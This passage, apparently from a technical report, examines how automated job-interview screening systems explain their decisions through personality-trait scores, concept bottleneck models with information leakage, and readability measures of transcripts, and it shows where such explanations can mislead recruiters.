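The jury gave the system 3.83 out of 5 for how well its explanations help people understand how the model works, compared with 2.40 for the Delft system. The jury's criteria did not include comparing the stated reasons with the forest's behaviour.

### Which trait is the main reason

In *I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman*, Malik and Goecke (2022) found that neuroticism predicts the invitation label better than any other single trait. This makes it a third candidate for the main reason, along with agreeableness, which comes first in the tree, and conscientiousness, which comes first in the regression on the labels.

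| Method | Trait that comes first | What the ranking measures |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five trait labels | Conscientiousness | Change in the predicted score when one trait changes and the other four stay the same |
| BU-NKU's tree, on predicted traits | Agreeableness | How much the knowledge that a trait is high or low reduces uncertainty about a yes or no |
| Regression on one trait label at a time | Neuroticism, reversed | How well a single trait predicts the score without the others |

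The three rankings need not conflict, because they answer different questions. The tree's measure is information gain. In the slides for their contest talk, *Multimodal Fusion and Decision Trees for Automatic Explainable Job Candidate Screening* (2017), Kaya and colleagues put the probability of an invitation at 0.198 for people low on agreeableness and 0.814 for people high on it. If half the clips are on each side, about half of all people are invited. The gain is then

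$$H(0.506) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.198) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.814) \approx 1 - 0.71 = 0.29$$

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, measured in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Knowing whether someone is high on agreeableness therefore removes a little under a third of the uncertainty. A rule that used only agreeableness would be right for about 81% of these clips. The team published no gains for the other traits. Since all the traits are strongly correlated, the gain for conscientiousness could have been nearly as large, and a slightly different set of training clips might have put it first.

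The choice of method can change the decision for an individual applicant as well as the wording. With the invented weights used for Lena in the previous section, Henrik's conscientiousness adds 0.102 to his invitation score and his agreeableness adds 0.005. The regression predicts a score of 0.60, almost entirely because he seems organised. If his conscientiousness were 0.40 instead of 0.80, the prediction would fall to 0.46, below the average, and he would not be invited. The tree would still accept him for the same two reasons as before.

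Agreeableness is also an awkward trait to put first, because the system estimates it worst. According to the scores Escalante and colleagues report for the test clips, its error for agreeableness was 19% smaller than the error from always guessing the average, compared with 36% smaller for conscientiousness. They also found agreeableness the hardest trait to classify as high or low. This weakness would not have shown up if the team chose the tree's splits on training clips, where the estimates look much better than they are.

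A system can truthfully report that agreeableness was the first split on an applicant's path, or that conscientiousness made the largest contribution under a stated formula. Neither fact shows that the forest's decision depended more on that trait than on anything else, but a recruiter who reads "the main reason was agreeableness" will probably take it to mean this.

### The woman who did not seem "genuine"

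One published explanation describes a woman who was rejected for low agreeableness and low extraversion, although she scored high on the other three traits. It adds that this combination probably "does not leave a genuine impression for job candidacy".

The tree cannot have produced this comment, since it outputs only a path and a yes or no, and the comment is not part of the general template either. It resembles a remark by Kaya and colleagues about an odd rule in their tree. They speculate that people who are low in agreeableness and extraversion and high in neuroticism and openness may seem insincere and arrogant. The explanation turns their guess about why the tree has this rule into a statement about a particular woman.

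The rule is easier to see in the examples that Kaya and colleagues give in their slides. Neuroticism is reversed here too.

| Agreeableness | Neuroticism, reversed | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Openness | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Low | Low | High | High | High | Yes |
| Low | High | Low | High | High | No |
| Low | High | High | Low | Low | Yes |
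| Low | High | High | Low | High | No |

The last row matches the rejected woman. The row above it differs only in openness, and its answer is yes, so under the tree, she would have been invited if she had seemed less imaginative.

Her explanation obscures this. The template for a rejection places every high trait after "although", so openness appears as a point in her favour even though it tipped the decision against her. The comment about the combination mentions openness, but a reader would not learn from it that lower openness would have meant an invitation. She would naturally conclude from the text that she should seem warmer and more outgoing.

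It is doubtful whether the rule reflects anything about observers. The trait labels rise and fall together, so people who are low on two traits and high on the other three are probably rare, and this branch of the tree may rest on few clips. If so, a few unusual votes could have reversed the answer. Kaya and colleagues call the rule an interesting case for psychologists, but they do not report how many clips it covers or whether it holds for new ones, which readers would need to know to tell whether there is anything to explain.

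In this data, low predicted agreeableness already means that the model predicts observers will find someone less authentic. Adding that she does not seem "genuine" therefore partly repeats the first reason, although it reads like a deeper one.

### Whether two stages cost accuracy

The sequential design avoids much of this trouble. Malik and Goecke report that predicting the traits first, and then the invitation from the traits, works better than predicting the invitation directly. They call the result surprising. The design compresses a whole video into five numbers before making the decision, so one would expect it to lose useful information.

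They used the First Impressions clips, except those with an invitation score between 0.4 and 0.6. This left 4,009 clips for training and 998 for testing, 5,007 in total. They trained models on words, sound or pictures to predict the traits and the invitation, then fitted further models to predict the invitation from the estimated traits alone. The table gives some of their results. "Score" is the contest's accuracy measure, and "yes or no" is the share of correct answers.

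| What the models used | Type of prediction | Direct | Through the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Score | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Sound | Score | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| Face, 3D network | Score | 0.910 | 0.91 |
| Words | Yes or no | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Sound | Yes or no | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Face, recurrent network | Yes or no | 81.1% | 85% |

Two stages do better in most of the comparisons, but often not by much. For words, the yes-or-no result is worse with two stages, by about 8 of the 998 test clips. The difference for sound is about 12 clips. Malik and Goecke give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

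Where the advantage is real, it may have little to do with personality. Five trait estimates can act as five noisy measurements of how much observers like someone, and combining them cancels some of the noise. Also, in the yes-or-no comparison for faces, the trait models learned from graded scores, which contain more information than the yes-or-no labels used to train the direct model.

The two-stage system also has an extra model at the end that can correct systematic errors. Because the middling clips were removed, no correct score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A direct model that avoids extreme scores will often predict scores in that gap, and a second model can learn to push them outwards. A fairer test would add a second model to the direct system too. If the two-stage system still did better, we could attribute more of its advantage to the traits.

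The result also leaves out the vloggers with scores near the middle. They are about half of the total, and a recruiter needs most help with applicants who are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Malik and Goecke acknowledge this limitation and say they wanted clear cases for their explanations. Their results are also not comparable with those from the contest, because always guessing 0.50 would be off by at least 0.10 on every clip they kept but close on many of the clips they left out.

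The study does support the more modest conclusion that a decision can pass through the traits without becoming much less accurate. The contest results, which include the middling clips, also support this. The sequential system of Bekhouche and colleagues, which used only the face, did almost exactly as well as the parallel baseline, which also used sound and transcripts. On this data, accuracy does little to justify giving trait reasons for a decision that bypasses the traits.

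The same may not hold for real hiring. The observers here had to assume that applicants could do the accounts. If interviewers also cared about that ability, five trait scores would miss part of what they were looking for.

Malik and Goecke also fitted decision trees to the observers' own trait labels. On their reduced test set, these trees predicted the invitation with a score of 0.96, or with 99% accuracy as a yes-or-no decision. The step from traits to invitation therefore adds almost no error when the traits are right, so most of the mistakes must come from estimating the traits. Madan (2025) tries to make that earlier step explainable too, by predicting personality and interview ratings from small units of head and facial movement. Without such an explanation, a sequential system could correctly report that it rejected Lena for seeming uneasy, but she could not tell what in the video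 made her seem that way.

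## How trait scores can carry hidden information

A system that computes its invitation score from only five trait scores can still reject Lena for something other than a trait. Her neuroticism score may also vary with her age, her sex or the lamp on her desk. If the final decision uses that variation, "rejected for seeming uneasy" is the wrong reason. Leakage is information in an intermediate score that the final decision uses, beyond what the score's name describes.

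### Concept bottlenecks and their training

The sequential design from the contest is an example of a concept bottleneck, a model that computes its final decision only from intermediate scores with human names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines it as two functions, one after the other:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In one of the paper's examples, *g* estimates features such as bone spurs, and *f* predicts arthritis severity from them. For an interview, *x* is the video, *ĉ* is the five trait scores, and *ŷ* is the invitation score. The observers' labels for the traits and the invitation are *c* and *y*.

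There are three ways to train the two functions.

- Independent training fits *g* to the observers' trait labels. It fits *f* to the same trait labels and the invitation labels, so *f* learns nothing from the scores that *g* produces.
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once.

(Here "sequential" describes the order of training. All three methods produce what the previous section called a sequential design.)

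Joint training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write as

$$\lambda\, L_c\big(g(x), c\big) + L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big)$$

*L_c* is the error in the trait scores, and *L_y* is the error in the invitation score. The weight λ determines how much the trait errors count. If λ is 0, the model isn't trained to make the five numbers match the traits, so it is an ordinary neural network with five arbitrary numbers in the middle.

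*Concept Bottleneck Models* found all three methods about as accurate as networks without a bottleneck. The methods differ in how easily they allow leakage. Suppose people in bright rooms get more invitations. Joint training then encourages *g* to store some information about brightness in the agreeableness score, because this lowers the invitation error and barely raises the score error as long as the score stays close to its label. Sequential training doesn't encourage this, but if the score contains information about brightness anyway, *f* can learn to use it. Independent training prevents *f* from learning this, though brightness can still shift the scores that *f* receives after training.

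### A score that also measures the lighting

Imagine 400 vloggers in four groups of 100, and a system with a single trait score. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Observers' agreeableness label | System's "agreeableness" score | Did observers invite them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, bright room | High | 0.9 | Yes |
| Agreeable, dim room | High | 0.7 | Yes |
| Not agreeable, bright room | Low | 0.4 | Yes |
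| Not agreeable, dim room | Low | 0.2 | No |

If scores above 0.5 count as high, the system is right about the agreeableness of all 400 people, so an auditor who compared its scores with the labels would find no mistakes.

Agreeableness alone cannot predict all the invitations. The best possible rule is right for all 200 agreeable people and for half of the other 200, which is 300 of 400, or 75%. But the final step can learn the rule "invite anyone who scores above 0.3", which is right every time.

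Ruth and Emil are equally disagreeable. Ruth sits in a dim room, so she gets an agreeableness score of 0.2 and a rejection. Emil sits in a bright room, so he gets 0.4 and an invitation. The system's explanation would be that Ruth did not seem agreeable enough. This is plausible and correctly describes the last step, since her score was below 0.3, but she would have been invited if her room had been brighter. The arithmetic would be the same if the groups were men and women instead of people in bright and dim rooms.

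Because of the leakage, correcting the trait scores can also lower accuracy. If a recruiter replaces every score with the observers' true label, 1 for high and 0 for low, Emil's group no longer meets the "above 0.3" rule for an invitation. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though every trait score is now correct.

### Cutting the scores to high or low

One remedy is to give the final step only "high" or "low". It then receives the same input for Ruth and Emil, and its accuracy falls to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from agreeableness alone.

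Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on artificial data. Their points form four clusters on a plane, and a line separates the two clusters that have a certain concept from the two that do not. A model that learns this concept gives each point a score that depends on its distance from the line. On each side of the line, the nearer cluster has a different final label from the farther one, so the score reveals the label even though knowing whether a point has the concept does not help predict it. The final step was right 85.6% of the time with the full scores, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the scores were reduced to yes or no.

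They also repeated an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and its data contained no 3s or 4s. It should have had to guess, but with full scores it was right 67.3% of the time. Cutting the scores lowered this to 50.5%.

The accuracy lost in these two experiments came from leakage, so losing it does no real harm. But cutting scores to yes or no can also destroy information that belongs to the concept. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' data sets, some points are inherently ambiguous, and that ambiguity helps predict the label. Cutting the scores reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9% because it removed the difference between an uncertain yes and a confident one. The researchers recovered most of the loss with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts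 switched off. They cut the score after each run and averaged the results, so the average reflected how often the answer changed between runs. Accuracy on the ambiguous data rose to 95.2%, while on the four clusters it stayed at 49.7%.

Researchers disagree on whether cutting scores into "high" and "low" removes all leakage. Lockhart and colleagues think it does, and Parisini and colleagues agree for models that also use independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found weaker leakage even in cut scores. This can happen in borderline cases. If a bright room adds 0.2 to everyone's agreeableness score, a person who would get 0.4 in a dim room gets 0.6 in a bright one and moves from "low" to "high". The final step then receives information about the room whenever someone is near the cut.

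There would be many such cases with apparent personality. The adapted BU-NKU system got a quarter of its high-or-low trait judgements wrong, so something other than the trait could often determine whether a person is judged high or low.

### Accuracy above the ceiling

If a model predicts the final label better than anyone could from the true concepts, its scores must contain something else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this to measure leakage:

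$$\Lambda = \max\big(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from the true concepts},\; 0\big)$$

In the example with the lamps, Λ is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points.

Their real test used pictures of clothing and eight concepts, such as "tops", that are too coarse to distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A simple classifier that received the true concepts was right 60.00% of the time, and they took this as the ceiling. A plain concept bottleneck was right 91.19% of the time, so

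$$\Lambda = 91.19 - 60.00 = 31.19 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is nearly as accurate as a network with no bottleneck, which reached 92.68%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the model's scores with the true concepts, its accuracy fell to about the ceiling, as it did with Ruth and Emil.

Their remedy is to specify in advance which concepts may influence which answers. "T-shirt", for instance, may depend on "tops" but not on the score for shoes. This reduced Λ to 0, and accuracy fell to about 57%. Two other models in the study, which reduced their scores to yes or no, reached 52% and 58%. On pictures of birds, where the 112 concepts are enough to identify every species, the same two models were only 3 and 7 points less accurate than the plain bottleneck. Preventing leakage therefore lowers accuracy much less when the list of concepts is complete.

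Λ is easy to understand, but it misses leakage in any model that stays below the ceiling, which is a serious problem for interview prediction. Malik and Goecke reached 99% with the observers' trait labels but only 85% with traits estimated from faces, so Λ is max(85 − 99, 0) = 0, and it would be 0 even if the estimated agreeableness depended mostly on the lighting.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of leakage that starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether the model's scores for them predict the label better than the concepts' true values do. The measure doesn't depend on the whole list of concepts. The paper illustrates leakage with a model that classifies celebrities' faces as male or female. The model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball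 team in the picture, which helps it predict "male". This is one of the closest published parallels to a trait score that depends on a vlogger's surroundings, though it is an illustration and not a measurement.

### Measuring leakage as information

Makonnen and colleagues ask how much the model's scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

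*H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for yes-or-no answers. The first term is the uncertainty about the invitation that remains after learning the true traits, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also learning the model's scores.

In the example with the lamps, observers invited all the agreeable people, so there is no uncertainty about them. For the others, the chance of an invitation is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average over everyone is 0.5 bits. The system's scores remove all of this uncertainty, because 0.4 always means yes and 0.2 always means no, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

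To estimate leakage in real data, one trains two models to predict the label, the first from the true concepts alone and the second from the true concepts plus the scores, and compares their errors. Makonnen and colleagues checked the method on simulated data in which they controlled the leakage. They varied the number of cases from 500 to 10,000, used 50 or 200 concepts, and ran each combination five times at each of 30 leakage levels. In nearly all the combinations, the estimates fell as the leakage decreased. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information, so small values need caution.

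Parisini and colleagues use two scores. Concepts-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy. It is 0.62 in the lamp example. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess in the information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

Parisini and colleagues tested these scores on three artificial data sets and two real ones, with pictures of birds and of skin lesions. Two models trained on artificial data show why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide. They were about equally accurate at predicting the concepts (99.3% and 99.5%) and the final label (99.0% and 99.1%). But when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model matched the accuracy of a final step trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short of it. Across eight test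 settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A larger λ reduced leakage in joint training but never eliminated it, and very large values made training fail.

A trait reason can be unfaithful even when the model's leakage score is low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage for four designs, with one training run each. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts in richer ways scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the picture rather than from its concepts. The ChaLearn organisers' baseline also bypasses its trait scores, so it could score just as low.

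### Whether some leakage is harmless

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage is a flaw in the basic design of these models. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from encoding other information. In the extreme, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the requirement.

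They propose adding a third error to the training objective, which penalises any part of a score that cannot be predicted from its concept. This pulls all inputs with the same true concept towards the same score. Ruth's 0.2 and Emil's 0.4 would move together until the final step could no longer distinguish them.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that preventing leakage makes models useless for most real tasks. People can rarely list every concept that matters, and a model restricted to an incomplete list must ignore relevant evidence. In his main example, the bird pictures with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds, while a model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside its concept scores identified 73.31%. The two models predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well.

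He calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concept list lacks and the information about each named concept stays in a part of the model that a person can change separately. To encourage this, he adds a penalty for errors the model makes when the true scores replace all its concept scores. With this penalty, the leaky model became more accurate when it received corrections.

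Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the model without leakage, while two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts normally. It is weaker evidence that a reason based on those concepts is adequate, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect and presumably produced most of the 26 additional points of accuracy.

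He also argues that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the prediction with the outcome. An incomplete list cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but without leakage it includes everything the model's prediction depended on.

Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions are not enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he later co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm to a prediction even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. This can happen because the final step has learned to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and extra information, and a correction changes only the scores. Suppose a system underestimates agreeableness in dim rooms, and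 its extra numbers compensate by adding something for dim rooms. If a recruiter raises Ruth's agreeableness score to its proper value, that addition stays in place, so the system compensates twice.

Verghese and colleagues also examined what happens when people correct only some of the concepts, as they usually would. They used 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all the concepts improved predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each correction that makes predictions worse reduced this to 51.4% and barely affected accuracy. The harm was mostly small, since these percentages count even a tiny worsening. But harm became more common as the concept lists became less complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage for incomplete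 lists.

### Five traits as an incomplete list

Five traits do not cover all the grounds for offering someone a job interview. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of leakage on personality or interview data, so applying either side's argument to traits used as reasons requires some extrapolation from data on birds and clothes.

In the ChaLearn data, unusually, the trait labels already account for nearly all the variation in the invitation labels. Leaked information can therefore add little, so leakage would probably be small by Makonnen and colleagues' measure. One could check this by predicting the invitation labels from the trait labels alone, then adding a system's trait scores and seeing whether the predictions improve on new clips.

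A small leakage value would not settle whether the scores measure traits. These measures count only information that helps predict the label, and they treat the observers' trait labels as the truth. If observers find attractive people more agreeable, attractiveness is part of the "true" concept and does not count as leakage. An agreeableness score that reflects the brightness of the room could also go undetected, because it adds nothing to what the observers' labels reveal. It would help to test directly how well the trait scores predict a speaker's sex or the brightness of the room, and whether they do so better than the observers' labels do.

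Using real hiring decisions as labels would create much stronger pressure to leak information through the trait scores. If interviewers preferred qualified accountants, joint training would reward a system for encoding any visible sign of the qualification in its conscientiousness score. Almudévar and colleagues' approach would remove such signs, so the system would give faithful trait reasons but ignore most of what an employer needs to know. Espinosa Zarlenga's approach would keep the signs, but the system would give only partial reasons.

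Espinosa Zarlenga's case is harder to make for applicants than for birds. The unlisted information in a bird picture is probably a wing pattern, but in an interview video it could be the applicant's sex, age or ethnicity. He accepts that fairness and privacy concerns are legitimate, but sets them aside because they apply to neural networks in general. He uses "benign" to mean that a model is accurate and responds properly to corrections, and a model that leaks an applicant's sex could meet both conditions.

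If an employer wants the extra accuracy, it is better to keep the unnamed information in a separate channel than to mix it into a score called "agreeableness". Kalampalikis and colleagues built such a channel for the clothing pictures and reached 92.43%. They switched it off at random during training so that the model would rely on the named concepts where it could, and they calculated how much each source contributed to the model's predictive power. A recruiter could then learn that, say, 60% of a system's predictive power comes from the traits and 40% from something else in the video. That figure would describe the whole system, not the decision about Lena, but it would at least show her that "uneasy" may be only part of the reason.

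The most direct remedy is to add the missing concepts. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three seasonal concepts to the eight for clothing, the ceiling rose from 60% to 100%, and the plain bottleneck's 92.00% no longer exceeded it. For interviews, this would mean adding scores for qualifications and experience to the five traits, but a 15-second clip of a vlogger shows very little of either.

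## Transcript content as a reason

Transcript reasons are easier to check than trait reasons in one respect, because anyone with a transcript can count its words and compare the total with the number a model used. An agreeableness score can't be checked this way, since nobody can say exactly what it measures. It is harder to find out whether the words in a transcript, or the number of them, much affected the decision.

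Suppose an applicant called Amara says this in her 15 seconds:

> People ask me how I stay organised. I just write a list before bed, cross things off during the day, and put whatever is left at the top of the next list.

A system that invites her could give three kinds of transcript reason.

- It could quote a passage: she was invited because she said "I just write a list before I go to bed". This claims that these words raised her score, so she would have scored lower if she had said something else in the same voice and with the same expression. An accurate quotation only proves that she said it.
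- It could cite a measure of her language: she was invited because she spoke 38 words. This claims that a number computed from the transcript raised her score. What she meant is irrelevant, since she would get the same number for reading out a recipe of the same length.
- It could name a trait inferred from her words: she was invited because what she says suggests that she is conscientious. This claims that the words raised an estimate of her conscientiousness and that the estimate raised her score. Either claim could be false.

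Recruiters can easily mistake one kind of reason for another. They might take "Her language was fluent" as the judgment of someone who listened to Amara, but a system could print it for anyone who speaks more than 35 words.

### The Delft system

The Delft team in the ChaLearn contest used measures of language. In *Human-Explainable Features for Job Candidate Screening Prediction*, Wicaksana and Liem describe a system built only from measurements that they could explain to someone without technical training.

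1. A program called OpenFace finds the speaker's face and tracks 18 small movements, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. For nearly all of them, the system records how often the movement occurs, its greatest intensity and its average intensity. This gives 52 numbers.
2. The system measures how much each point of the face image changes during the clip and summarises this in three numbers.
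3. It computes eight readability indices from the transcript. These are formulas that estimate how difficult a text is, often as the American school grade a reader would need to have reached.
4. It counts the words in the transcript and the number of different words. Amara's counts would be 38 and 32.
5. It treats these four sets of measurements separately. Principal component analysis, the technique mentioned earlier for replacing correlated measurements with uncorrelated mixtures, reduces each set to a few mixtures that retain 90% of the variation. A linear regression then predicts the invitation score from the mixtures.
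6. It averages the four predictions, giving each the same weight.
7. It writes a report that lists the measurements one by one.

The system also predicts the five traits, but in parallel, so the trait estimates don't affect the invitation score. Every step after the measurements is a weighted sum, so one can calculate exactly how much each measurement raised or lowered a person's score. This can't be calculated for the forest in the BU-NKU system.

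For each measurement, the report gives the speaker's value, the range of values in the 6,000 training clips, and the speaker's percentile (the percentage of those clips with a lower value). In his master's thesis, *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction* (2017), Wicaksana argues for percentiles over BU-NKU's "high" and "low", which treat someone just above the average like someone far above it, as happened to Henrik.

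The thesis also describes a later version that adds measurements of the voice and of emotional expressions, and learns how to weight the separate predictions. This version scored 0.8950 for the invitation, compared with 0.8877 for the contest version. Its error is about 11% smaller than that of always guessing the average, while the contest version's is 5% smaller. The later version is still made of weighted sums, so it is no less transparent.

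### Language as a hint of mental ability

Wicaksana and Liem included the transcript because of findings in organisational psychology that tests of general mental ability, such as intelligence tests, are inexpensive and predict job performance better than personality does. Nobody had tested the vloggers' intelligence, so the researchers reasoned that a speaker's language, such as her use of difficult words, might indicate it indirectly.

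They point out that readability indices were designed for written texts, usually longer than a few sentences. They also acknowledge having no formal proof that any of their measurements is a valid predictor of personality or suitability for an interview. The labels came from online workers, whose situation was very different from the formal assessments in the research they cite. They therefore reported every measurement instead of selecting the "good" ones, and compared speakers with one another instead of treating the values as absolute. They admit that the report may overwhelm its reader.

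The workers who supplied the labels were also told to take the candidates' competence for granted. Workers who did so would have ignored signs of intelligence when choosing whom to invite, so a model trained on their choices would probably not learn to favor candidates who show those signs.

The correlations in Wicaksana's thesis suggest another explanation for the effect of word count, which is that observers may prefer people who talk without hesitating. Of all the measurements he tested, including those of the face and voice, word count has the highest correlation with the invitation label (0.275). Its correlation with looking comfortable, the reverse of neuroticism, is even higher (0.303). Since all the clips last about 15 seconds, word count is essentially a measure of speed: 47 words is 188 words a minute, and 31 words is 124. Word count would then be a measure of delivery, which a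 system could obtain from the sound without recognizing any words.

One of the vloggers uses sign language, so that clip has no transcript. The lowest word count in the system's reports is 0. If the system recorded the signer as saying nothing, it lowered the score for a lack of words, which in this case had nothing to do with fluency or intelligence.

The written report introduces the word count with the remark that "cognitive capability may be important for the job". The designers included the measurement for this reason, but the model gives extra words a positive weight because workers tended to choose people who said more. A recruiter who reads the remark next to the score could easily conclude that the system rated the speaker as intelligent.

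### Eight verdicts on the same few words

Wicaksana's thesis reports on one clip in full. The speaker in that clip received an invitation score of 0.47. The table shows the readability results, and its second column describes what each formula uses.

| Index | What it uses | Value | Level printed in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Letters per word, words per sentence | 2.7 | Second grade |
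| Flesch-Kincaid | Syllables per word, words per sentence | 3.4 | – |
| LIX | Share of long words, words per sentence | 20.0 | Fourth grade |
| RIX | Long words per sentence | 1.0 | Fourth grade |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per word, sentences per 100 words | 5.3 | – |
| Gunning Fog | Share of words with three or more syllables, words per sentence | 6.4 | Seventh grade |
| SMOG | Words with three or more syllables per sentence | 7.5 | – |
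| Flesch Reading Ease | Syllables per word, words per sentence | 86.8 | Easy |

Different measures in the report place the same words at second-grade, fourth-grade and seventh-grade level. The report includes a warning that the measures may disagree because several of them were designed for longer, written texts, but it does not help a recruiter choose between them.

The percentiles agree much better. On the seven indices where a higher value means more difficult language, the speaker is always between the 28th and 31st percentile. This supports the decision to compare speakers with one another, but the seven results are not independent, because every formula depends on the number of sentences in the transcript.

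The printed values fit a transcript of 29 words, 38 syllables and three sentences, but the same report gives the word count as 31, so two parts of the program evidently counted words differently. Three of the indices fit only if the program also rounded the average sentence length down from 9.67 words to 9. Without this rounding, the Flesch-Kincaid grade would have been 3.6 instead of 3.4. These errors are small, but they show that the values are less precise than the six decimal places in the report suggest.

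A more obvious mistake is that the program put the speaker's average facial movement at percentile 0 and then printed "this person moves a lot". The system is simple enough for a reader to notice this contradiction, which is an advantage over systems that print only a conclusion.

### A school grade that depends on full stops

Speech has no punctuation, so whoever types the transcript decides where each sentence ends. Readability indices depend on those decisions, but they are used as measures of the speaker.

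The Flesch-Kincaid formula is

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Amara's transcript has 38 words, about the average for a clip, and 50 syllables. The version above has four sentences, which gives

$$0.39 \times \frac{38}{4} + 11.8 \times \frac{50}{38} - 15.59 \approx 3.6$$

Another transcriber might have put commas after "organised" and "day", where Amara continues with "and". This leaves two sentences:

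$$0.39 \times \frac{38}{2} + 11.8 \times \frac{50}{38} - 15.59 \approx 7.3$$

Amara's score has risen by almost four school grades, although her words are the same. If they were punctuated as a single sentence, her grade would be 14.8, which corresponds to the third year of university. A few doubtful full stops would hardly matter in a long text, but each one has a large effect in a clip with so few sentences.

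Very short texts can produce absurd Flesch-Kincaid grades. The lowest grade in the training clips is −15.2, which the formula gives for a single word in which the program finds no syllables.

The punctuation probably affects the explanation more than the decision. In Wicaksana's data, the Flesch-Kincaid grade correlates at only 0.142 with the invitation label and accounts for about 2% of the variation. Used alone, the readability indices also predicted the invitation worse than any of the other five sets of measurements he tested. A change of four grades would therefore move Amara's invitation score only slightly. But a recruiter who reads "third grade" will form a different opinion of her from one who reads "seventh grade", and may act on it.

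Even a reliable grade would be an odd reason to invite someone. The indices estimate how hard a text is to read, and according to the report, a higher value on several of them usually raises the score. Employers often want people who can explain things simply, for example in teaching, sales or customer support. A system trained on these votes would slightly disadvantage such people.

### What counted for one person

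The Delft report marks the measurements that are supposed to matter most. For each of the four sets, the program finds the two mixtures with the largest regression coefficients, positive or negative. It then finds the measurements that contribute most to these mixtures and adds a note saying whether a higher value typically raises or lowers the score.

This note describes the model in general, and it is the same for everyone because the coefficients are. The reports on the speakers with 47 and 31 words contain identical notes about word count, although the first speaker is at the 62nd percentile and the second at the 25th. The word count presumably helped the first speaker and hurt the second, but the reader has to work this out from the percentile.

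A reason for one person's score needs the coefficient multiplied by that person's deviation from the average, as in the calculation for Lena in an earlier section. For the Delft system, the contribution of measurement *j* is

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{1}{4}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)\sum_k b_k\, v_{jk}$$

Here *x_j* is the person's value and *x̄_j* is the average. The coefficient of mixture *k* is *b_k*, and *v_jk* is the weight of the measurement in that mixture. The sum includes all the routes by which the measurement can affect the prediction, some of which may cancel out. The factor of ¼ is needed because the system averages four predictions.

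Suppose Amara frowns throughout her clip. The effects in the table are invented, but their directions match the correlations in the thesis. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.

| Measurement | Change in final score per standard deviation | Amara's distance from the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | +0.010 | 0 standard deviations | 0 |
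| Flesch-Kincaid grade | +0.002 | +0.5 | +0.001 |
| Time with lowered brow | −0.006 | +2.0 | −0.012 |

Word count has the largest effect in general, so the report would mark it as important. It did not affect Amara's score because she spoke an average number of words. Her frown lowered her score the most, but the report would not mark it as important if other facial measurements had larger coefficients.

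The program's rule is also weak because the size of a coefficient depends on how much the mixture varies. If people hardly differ on a mixture, its coefficient can be large even though the mixture barely changes anyone's score. Multiplying the coefficient by the person's deviation corrects this too.

The invented figure of 0.010 for word count is probably close to the real one. If the invitation labels follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, an average distance of 0.118 from the mean implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. With a correlation of 0.275, an applicant one standard deviation above average on word count would have an expected label about 0.04 above average. Averaging the four predictions reduces this to 0.01. Even the best single transcript measure in the system can therefore explain only a small part of why one applicant scored 0.6 and another 0.4.

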